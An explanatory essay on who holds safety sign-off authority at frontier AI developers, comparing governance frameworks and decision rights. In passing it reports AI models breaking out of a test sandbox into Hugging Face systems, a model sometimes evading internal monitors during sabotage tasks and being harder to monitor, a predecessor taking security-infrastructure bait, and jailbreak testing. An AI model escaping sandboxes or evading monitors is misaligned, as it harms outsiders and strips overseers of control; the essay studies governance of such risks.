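# Who should hold safety sign-off authority in AI development, and whether it should match the knowledge needed to judge

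## What a safety sign-off is and which rights it contains

A safety sign-off is the formal decision that an AI model, a training run or a deployment is safe enough to go ahead. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make such decisions several times in the life of one model, mostly internally and under rules they wrote themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve developers that had published such rules by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

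Someone still has to apply the rules by reading the test results, judging whether the conditions are met, and approving or refusing the work, often while colleagues wait to start. An approver is a person or body that must consent before the work may proceed. Who the approver should be depends on what they have to decide, which changes over the life of a model.

### One model, three go-aheads

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a convenient example because the company wrote in some detail about holding it back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main protections are sealed-off computing environments ("sandboxes") during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misbehaviour at scale once the public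 has access.

The first go-ahead is for a large training run. Much of the risk at this stage comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The tasks often involve running code and using tools, so the model acts on computers while it learns. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models, which were not the ones that had broken out. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while staff used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and responds to human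 oversight. The large run restarted on August 28.

The model that the run will produce does not exist yet, so an approver at this point has to make a prediction from indirect evidence: how smaller or earlier models behaved, how well the sandbox holds, and how much of the activity the monitors cover. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

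Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, whether or not the public has access. The Hugging Face break-in showed that it can affect outsiders. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the event to a new aircraft falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. Astra had no part in that incident, but it soon raised the same worry. On August 7, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that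 did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, and a period of restricted use before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent.

Outsiders usually see much less of this second go-ahead, for internal release, than of the third, for public release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that companies have become more open about public releases, while far less is known about how they decide on internal ones.

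Public release exposes the model to the largest number of people, including some who will work hard to misuse it. The approver has options between yes and no, such as releasing the model in steps, restricting access to selected users, or keeping it on the developer's own servers to monitor its use. OpenAI released Astra broadly but at first reserved its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The three go-aheads can also overlap. Within the same few weeks in August, OpenAI was holding back training runs for future versions of Astra, restricting internal use of the current version, and preparing that version for release.

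### What lies before the approver

Capability tests come first and measure what a model can do when testers try hard to bring it out. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the result was hard to interpret because the training data might have contained the answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

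Test results mean little to an approver without a line to compare them with. A capability threshold is such a line: a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add protections or stop. OpenAI uses two. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new kind of threat, and needs them during development as well. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

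- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI decided by September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold. Words in its definition, such as "many" and "hardened", are open to interpretation, and no single score determined the result. Even this seemingly mechanical step was a judgement by people who understood the tests.

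Developers also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Some treat a threshold as a point at which to stop, and give little detail on anything else. Others, as Ziosi and colleagues describe, set a series of thresholds that each require specific protections. Many leave out a safety margin for the chance that the tests understated the model's ability.

A safety sign-off also covers the safeguards and the evidence that they work. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cyber requests in that set, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a second experiment, the testers gave each model the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and left surrounding security infrastructure within reach as bait. Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the bait in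 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, partly because a model may recognise that it is in a test.

Residual risk is the risk that safeguards do not remove. Some of Astra's residual risk was visible at release. The model layer alone let through 8.5 percent of the jailbreak requests, leaving them for other defences to catch. The system card also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, and that its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

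An approver uses such facts to estimate how large the remaining risk is and to decide whether a risk of that size is worth bearing. The second judgement is called risk acceptance. Two people can agree on the odds of a serious cyberattack and disagree about whether a product launch justifies them. In commercial aviation, a public body makes part of this judgement, since the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That wording contains no number, so whoever approves a release under it also decides what counts as sufficient. Adding risks up is also difficult. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers mostly judge each kind of risk separately, and that it remains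 unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

### The people around the decision

Several groups of staff have a claim to take part. Researchers design and train the model, and they usually know most about how it behaves and why. Evaluators build the tests and try to make the model fail. Security engineers look after the sandboxes, the networks and the files that contain the model. Product staff know what customers want and what a delay costs. They also have to work with safeguards that err on the side of caution; OpenAI warned users that Astra's would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Lawyers check the company's legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Executives weigh all of this against the company's finances and plans, and a board of directors appoints and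 can dismiss the chief executive.

No group on this list knows everything relevant to the decision. An evaluator may know how often a model evades a monitor but not whether the company could survive a six-month delay. A chief executive may be in the opposite position. Saying that one of them should "sign off" is therefore too vague unless we specify which part of the decision they would make.

### Four steps of a decision

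In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into four steps to explain why large corporations survive although their managers own little of them. This division is standard in economics. The steps are initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly).

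Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation as "decision management" because the same people usually do both. They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". In AI development, a research team proposes a training run and later operates it, while an executive approves it and someone checks how it went. Fama and Jensen use "monitoring" to mean checking what people do, whereas AI developers mostly use it to mean watching the model. A company needs both, since someone must also find out whether the team that promised a secure sandbox built one.

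They separate management from control because managers who do not bear a major share of the gains and losses from their decisions are more likely to act against the interests of those who do. The remedy is to have someone else ratify and monitor the decisions. One person can manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision. Accountants follow the same principle when they recommend that the employee who sends bills should not record the payments.

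Fama and Jensen allow an exception when one person or a few people have the specific knowledge relevant to decisions, meaning knowledge that is hard to pass on to others. It is then efficient to let those people both manage and control the decisions. Ownership protects everyone else, because in a small partnership the people who decide also own the business and lose money when they make mistakes.

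Fama and Jensen's argument needs adjusting before it fits AI safety. They were concerned with investors, who put money into a firm under a contract and stand to lose it. Hugging Face had made no such agreement about the test that went wrong. When harm falls on outsiders, the staff who propose a risky run bear even less of the loss than an ordinary manager does, which strengthens the case for having someone else ratify it. Giving staff shares also stops working as a remedy, because shares tie a researcher's fortune to the company's profits, which a delay for safety may reduce. The board may not solve the problem either, because Fama and Jensen place it at the top of the system of control to protect shareholders. Whether it protects anyone else depends on duties outside their theory.

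The theory also leaves a tension between independence and knowledge unresolved. In large organisations, where knowledge is scattered, Fama and Jensen expect control as well as management to move towards the people who have the relevant knowledge. For most business decisions, a firm can give control to someone who understands the proposal but didn't make it. At the frontier of AI research, the only people who fully understand a training run may be those who want to start it. A company then has to give up some independence or some knowledge, or spend money on creating a second group that has both.

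### The rights inside a sign-off

The four steps are stages of a decision. Inside a company, they become decision rights, which are recognised powers to take, block, stop or review a particular decision. In everyday use, "sign-off" refers to at least six of these rights without distinguishing them.

The right to propose is the right to submit a plan for decision. Researchers use it when they ask to resume a paused training run. People can easily underrate this right, because the proposer chooses the size of the run, the tools the model will have and the deadline for a decision, and everyone involved later reacts to that plan.

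Advising means giving an opinion that the decision-maker may be required to hear but need not follow. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group whose guidance on a release can range from approval to a request for further tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that company leaders then make the final decision. Outsiders can also advise. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes deep access to unreleased models, training data and staff, with published reports as one result. An adviser with that much access may know more than the decision-maker but has no power to delay a launch.

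The right to approve is the right to give the consent that lets work proceed. At OpenAI, the company's leaders approve releases, and the Safety Advisory Group only advises on them. But the group approves the company's threat models, which are written accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. The same people can therefore approve one decision and only advise on another, so job titles are a poor guide to who holds which right.

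A veto is the right to block a proposal by withholding consent. A sole approver's right to approve is also a veto, but when five people must all approve, each holds a veto and none can start the work alone. A veto can also exist without any general power to approve. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff reviewed the paused research jobs one at a time to determine whether each could safely resume. Whoever made that check could keep a job paused but had no say over whether the research was worth doing.

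The right to stop lets its holder halt work already under way until others have reviewed it. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Software then carries out the order. In *Control Room*, which describes a central system for tracking research jobs, OpenAI promises that a model's output will end within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system refuses all requests if it breaks down, as Raj reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026).

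When nobody acts, work that needs approval waits, but work that people can only stop continues, so a hesitant or absent person lets it go ahead. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes pausing the default once an alarm has sounded, because doubt then counts as a reason to pause. To justify a pause, the person on call therefore doesn't need to know that the model is dangerous, only that she cannot rule it out.

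To overrule is to replace a decision that someone else was entitled to make. A board overrules executives when it orders them to withdraw a model they have released. A research director overrules the safety team by restarting a job it has paused, if the company allows it. The right to overrule matters so much to the other rights because a veto that a manager can quickly cancel is close to advice.

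Once these rights are separated, "who should sign off?" has no single answer. For a release like Astra's, product staff might propose and evaluators advise. Security engineers could hold a veto over the environment the model runs in, an executive could approve the release, on-call staff could stop the model at night, and the board could overrule them all. Each role requires different knowledge. Advisers must be able to read the test results for their advice to have any value, whereas a board may mainly need to recognise when its executives have stopped listening to the people who can read them.

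Approval is the hard case because it releases the work and covers both the size of the risk and the choice to bear it. Judging the size of the risk is largely a technical matter, but choosing to bear it is a decision about other people's safety and the company's money, on which technical staff have no special standing. Must an approver be able to judge the evidence personally, or is it enough to rely on others who can? If people who cannot judge it already hold approval rights, should the company teach them, give them a lesser right such as the right to advise or to stop the work, or remove them from the sign-off list?

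## Who signs off at the leading AI developers

In their published policies, AI developers mostly give executives the final decision. Technical staff gather the evidence, a specialist officer or committee may comment on it, and the chief executive or a small leadership team decides. At some companies, the board can then intervene. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and G42 differ a good deal in how they arrange these steps, but none is known to require the person who approves a model to be able to judge the evidence.

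### From advice to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI sets out its procedure in Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. Staff run automated tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a capability threshold, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. If the model needs safeguards, the group also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, evidence of how well they work, and an assessment of the residual risk.

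The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the appendix defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. That person makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", or delay a decision by withholding its advice.

The group has more influence earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, and can call for more evidence before recommending anything. By the time the chief executive sees a recommendation, other people have settled what counts as dangerous and what to measure. Under Appendix B, a busy chief executive could end up ratifying whatever they propose, while one determined to launch could ignore them.

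The members of OpenAI's advisory group are leaders from across the company, chosen to bring "a diversity of perspectives" to the evidence on catastrophic risk. Leadership appoints them for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI mentions continuity of knowledge and experience as a reason for reappointing people, but sets no qualification for joining or chairing the group or for making the final decision. The group may ask outside specialists for independent opinions, for instance on biological risk, so knowledge is available to the decision-maker but not guaranteed. The advisers also depend on the person they advise, since a member who opposes a launch may be up for reappointment by the same executive a few months later.

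The chief executive's role is largely to decide whether to accept the risk. The framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets no limit on how probable such harm may be, so the chief executive must judge what probability is acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, recommends in its comparison of developers, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would give the group a veto and put more authority with people who have the knowledge to judge safety. But the group would then also decide which risks are worth bearing, which its members have no special mandate to do, and the executives it could block would still appoint those members. The reform would need new appointment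 rules to achieve much.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the rules of California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new document sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to recording why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. This helps an approver who is not a specialist, since she can at least check whether those conditions have occurred.

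The document is vaguer about who that approver is. It says a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use, but not by whom, and readers have to go back to Appendix B for more detail on how deployment is governed. The one new body is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees these risks for EU purposes, and the document doesn't state that its directors need a technical background.

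In a post of November 18, 2026, OpenAI also says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under Appendix B, the group reviews the reports for every deployment the framework covers, so "may" could mean that some of the new reviews end at a lower level of the company. However, a blog post is weak evidence that anyone's formal rights have changed.

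### The board's safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the chief executive. Under Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, a late-2025 Associated Press interview with the committee's chair, describes the committee as a four-person panel that can halt releases. Kolter himself gave a milder example, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or insisted on changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

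A power to halt is much stronger than a power to request, and a reversal comes only after somebody else has decided. Appendix B does not require the committee's consent for a release, so on paper a model can launch before the committee has finished reading about it. A later reversal may still limit the damage if OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot undo an attack the model has already carried out. Because its record is confidential, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the committee works as a check or is a last resort that nobody uses.

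The committee's members know more than its rules require. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, commanded U.S. Cyber Command. Both backgrounds are useful for judging a model like Astra. The committee also gained some independence when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024, because he had been helping to review decisions he was responsible for.

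In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the nonprofit foundation's board but not the for-profit company's. He may attend the for-profit board's meetings as an observer and see its information about AI safety decisions. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

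Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, thought Kolter was a good choice. He was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. That condition seems right, because four directors cannot rerun the tests themselves, however well they understand machine learning, and without staff of their own they have to rely on summaries by the company they oversee.

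### A disputed reorganisation and a lawsuit

Much of this structure is under revision. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the Hugging Face break-in and the finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

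OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so by September 1, when it designated Astra as Critical in a post that still linked to the 2025 version. The post itself described the safeguards for that level. No updated framework appears to have come out by late November 2026, so Appendix B is still the best available account of who decides.

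OpenAI tightened some rules without waiting for the rewrite. It made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes roughly 20 percent more computing power. The model that escaped had been running without monitoring. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI made this error of technical judgement even though it had many people qualified to make such judgements.

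OpenAI also reorganized the staff who supply the Safety Advisory Group with evidence, though it disputes the extent of the change. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered the report and added the company's reply the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

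Both sides agree that responsibility is now divided by subject, but they disagree about whether the result is still a team. The division matters for sign-off either way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the preparedness team compiled the safeguards into the report for the Safety Advisory Group, according to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute. A specialist owner may well assess biological risk better than a general team would. But someone must still notice when a model's cyber skills weaken the safeguards against its biological ones, and Constantin argues that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. Jain may have that overview. OpenAI's reply establishes that the specialists report to her, but not whether anyone is responsible for combining their assessments before a release.

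In November 2026 the state of California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety and accountability. These are one party's claims at the start of a lawsuit, but they are notable partly because Bonta negotiated the 2025 agreement in which OpenAI promised to put safety first. In his quoted remarks, he does not identify who approved the work behind any of the incidents, so it is unclear whether the sign-off procedure failed, staff bypassed it, or it did not cover that work.

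### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made go/no-go decisions together, whereas OpenAI has one person in that role. The officer's main task was to reduce catastrophic risk by ensuring that the policy was well designed and properly carried out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the officer's duties, which include approving relevant training and deployment decisions and ensuring that the policy gets enough resources. If both people had to approve a decision, the officer had a veto over the chief executive, which nobody in OpenAI's management has.

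Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them. The distinction recalls Fama and Jensen's argument for separating the management of a decision from its control. An officer who helps to design the policy, oversees its implementation and then approves decisions under it is partly checking their own work, but probably understands the evidence better than a detached reviewer would. The arrangement in version 2.2 sacrificed some independence for that knowledge and relied on other bodies to make up for the loss.

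Anthropic told its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an additional overseer outside the board, about a deployment decision before going ahead. The trust also received the Safeguards Report and the feedback from inside and outside the company. Advance notice gave both bodies an opportunity to object, but Anthropic did not need their consent.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced a requirement that the board and the trust approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on "marginal risk", which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains is the risk a developer adds to what other developers are already creating. A company that reasons this way can conclude that its model is dangerous and still release it, on the grounds that rivals have made the danger unavoidable. The argument is sometimes correct, but it is also very convenient for a company competing with those rivals. It is more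 about whether to accept a risk than how large the risk is, so it makes sense not to give the final say to the managers leading that competition, even if trustees know less about the tests.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions limit what the company may decide, but they do not add another approver.

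The same revision of Anthropic's policy removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, which the Future of Life Institute wants it to restore. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and lists a version 3.3 that took effect on May 26, 2026. The roles of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may have changed since version 2.2, so that version is better evidence of how Anthropic once designed its sign-off than of who has sign-off authority today.

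### The other developers

Google DeepMind used to be more open about who decides. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that could review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Stelling and colleagues found only a reference to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may well still meet, but an outsider who wanted to know whether the approvers understood the evidence could no longer find out which body to ask about.

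At Meta, research and product teams review the residual risk, joined by a multidisciplinary group if necessary. A leadership team then approves the release, halts it or asks for more tests. The Future of Life Institute points out that the policy does not make clear who belongs to the leadership team. xAI assigns "risk owners" but does not explain how it reaches a deployment decision. Under its policy, the expected benefits of a model may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark, so a bad test result does not necessarily stop a release.

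Microsoft delegates authority over these risks to designated senior executives. Of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied, only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a dedicated risk committee in its management. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel.

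The table compares these arrangements. In the last column, "silent" means the document contains no requirement. "None reported" is a weaker claim, meaning only that neither Stelling and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute describes a requirement in their accounts of the company's governance.

| Developer and document | Who advises | Who decides | Who can review or overrule | Expertise required of the approver |
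|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board committee reviews; board may reverse | Silent |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | Internal teams and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust informed beforehand; since version 3.0, their approval needed in marginal-risk cases | None reported |
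| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Not named | "Appropriate governance function" | Not named | None reported |
| Microsoft, framework as scored by Stelling and colleagues | Not reported | Designated senior executives | Internal audit, of uncertain scope | None reported |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Research and product teams; multidisciplinary group as needed | A leadership team, members not named | None reported | None reported |
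| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Not named | Not defined | Not named | None reported |
| G42, framework as scored by Stelling and colleagues | Outside experts, at the company's discretion | Frontier AI Governance Board, though perhaps only as adviser | Yearly external audit of compliance | None reported, but seats go with named offices |

G42's arrangement suggests how a company could require expertise without setting an exam. If committee seats go with particular offices, anyone competent enough to be Head of Technology Risk brings that competence to the committee. This depends on the company hiring well for those offices. It also does little to help a committee judge evidence outside every member's field, such as a biological test that might come before a committee of risk managers and a lawyer.

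Some developers outside this group come closer to matching authority with knowledge. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the Chief Scientist. NVIDIA's policy describes risk management teams with the "authority and expertise to intervene". Policies rarely mention the two together, though this one does not specify the roles. Naver, a South Korean internet company, by contrast leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee. Stelling and colleagues do not count any of the three among the frontier leaders. Smaller developers might find it easier to promise that authority will match knowledge, because their models test that promise less severely.

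### How the policies score

Stelling and colleagues also graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent means the criterion is absent from the document, and 100 percent means the company meets it in full. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

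Governance scores were low, with a median of 20 percent. Anthropic led with 49 percent, followed by G42 (38), OpenAI (35), Microsoft (25), NVIDIA (23), Amazon (21), Naver (18), xAI (16), Meta (15), Google DeepMind (12), Magic (10) and Cohere (7). A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 75 percent, and the gap between that figure and actual scores was wider than in any other part of the study. The researchers suggest that developers could borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas parts of the science of measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, the low scores reflect choices more than technical obstacles.

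OpenAI scored 90 percent for having an advisory committee and 90 percent for a board committee that oversees risk, but zero for an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 percent for its executive risk officer and 10 percent for an advisory committee. OpenAI had chosen to put safety knowledge in a group that advises the decision-maker, while Anthropic had put it in one of the people who decide.

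Within decision-making, the companies scored highest on procedures for go/no-go decisions, with ten of the twelve reaching at least 50 percent. Yet the study also concludes that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. A policy can evidently describe thresholds, reports and reviews in some detail and still be vague about who has this authority, which is the most important right in the procedure.

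There are good reasons not to treat the scores as a ranking of safety. The study measured whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the document on test results that its draft policy had led people to expect. A company with careful habits and a short policy would score badly. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and some of the scoring depended on judgement. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy and does not reflect the changes in 2026.

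The study also has no governance criterion devoted to whether the people who approve can understand what they are approving. Its criteria cover risk owners, committees, officers, audits, boards, culture and transparency. A company could therefore earn full marks for its committees even if their members could not understand an evaluation report.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Commitment 8 of the code deals with responsibility. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory has to define and document who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation, and to fill several roles:

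- the owners of the risks;
- at least one member of the company's management body who supports and monitors the work on them;
- someone, such as the head of internal audit, who gives the board assurance that the process is adequate;
- a board committee or an independent body that oversees the whole.

A separate measure requires that go/no-go decisions depend on whether the risks are acceptable.

Two further duties in the code come closest to addressing expertise. A company must give those responsible enough staff, money and computing power, and access to information. It must also promote a culture in which they take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to risk, with room to challenge decisions and protection for whistleblowers. A willing approver needs resources and information to learn, or to hire people who already know. However, the summary contains no test of the approver's competence,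 and access to a report is of limited use to someone who cannot interpret it.

The oversight role of OpenAI's Irish board seems to result from these rules. The company had to assign oversight to someone for EU purposes, and it chose the directors of the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. This fills a formal role, but how much it improves decisions depends on what the directors know and how early they hear about a model, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't specify either.

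California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers internal deployment, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI also uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address this law, so the document describes the internal governance practices meant to ensure that staff carry out the procedures.

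Publishing a sign-off procedure gives it some legal weight, since a company that skips its own steps risks a penalty. It may also lead a company to promise less, because a developer risks a penalty for bypassing an expert approver it named, but not for never naming one. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code, as these sources describe them, requires a check on whether an approver can judge the evidence. A chief executive with no training in machine learning could be the sole approver under both, provided the company had filled the other roles and followed its own procedure.

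## What an approver would have to know

A company that wanted its approvers to judge the evidence would first have to decide which evidence they needed to judge. A release decision involves several questions, and training for one may be useless for another.

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, is a useful case because tests did not settle whether the model had a dangerous biological capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop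 one of a new kind.

Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reached CB-1, and treated it as if it had. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and released the same model to the general public as Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards.

### Six questions in one decision

An approver would first have to know what the model can do. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. To interpret these scores, an approver would also have to know how the testers got them. Safety training makes a model refuse such tasks, which lowers its score, so several of the results come from an earlier version without that training. Even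 that version sometimes refused or underperformed, so someone who knows machine learning would ask how much higher the scores could have been.

An approver would also have to know whether the tests measure the dangerous capability. Another test checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, well short of the level that Anthropic would count as even a "low concern". But Anthropic has little confidence in this test and plans to drop it, because the automatic scoring may reject designs that could work and accept designs that would never produce a functioning virus. It takes laboratory knowledge to see why the low score is such weak evidence of safety.

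The approver also needs a view of how harm would happen. In biology, much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and cannot easily get from a text. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making a weapon, a model that explains things well adds less danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute its importance and warn that safety assessments relying on it may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Two specialists who disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge could therefore judge the danger differently from the same virology scores.

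ExploitBench, a computer security test that OpenAI also used on Astra, checks mechanically whether an attack works, so there is little doubt about what the model achieved. It is harder to know how effective a working attack would be against an organisation with monitoring and a security team. Anthropic's cyber tiers depend on whether a model still needs human help to complete a large operation, and a virologist has no particular expertise in judging that.

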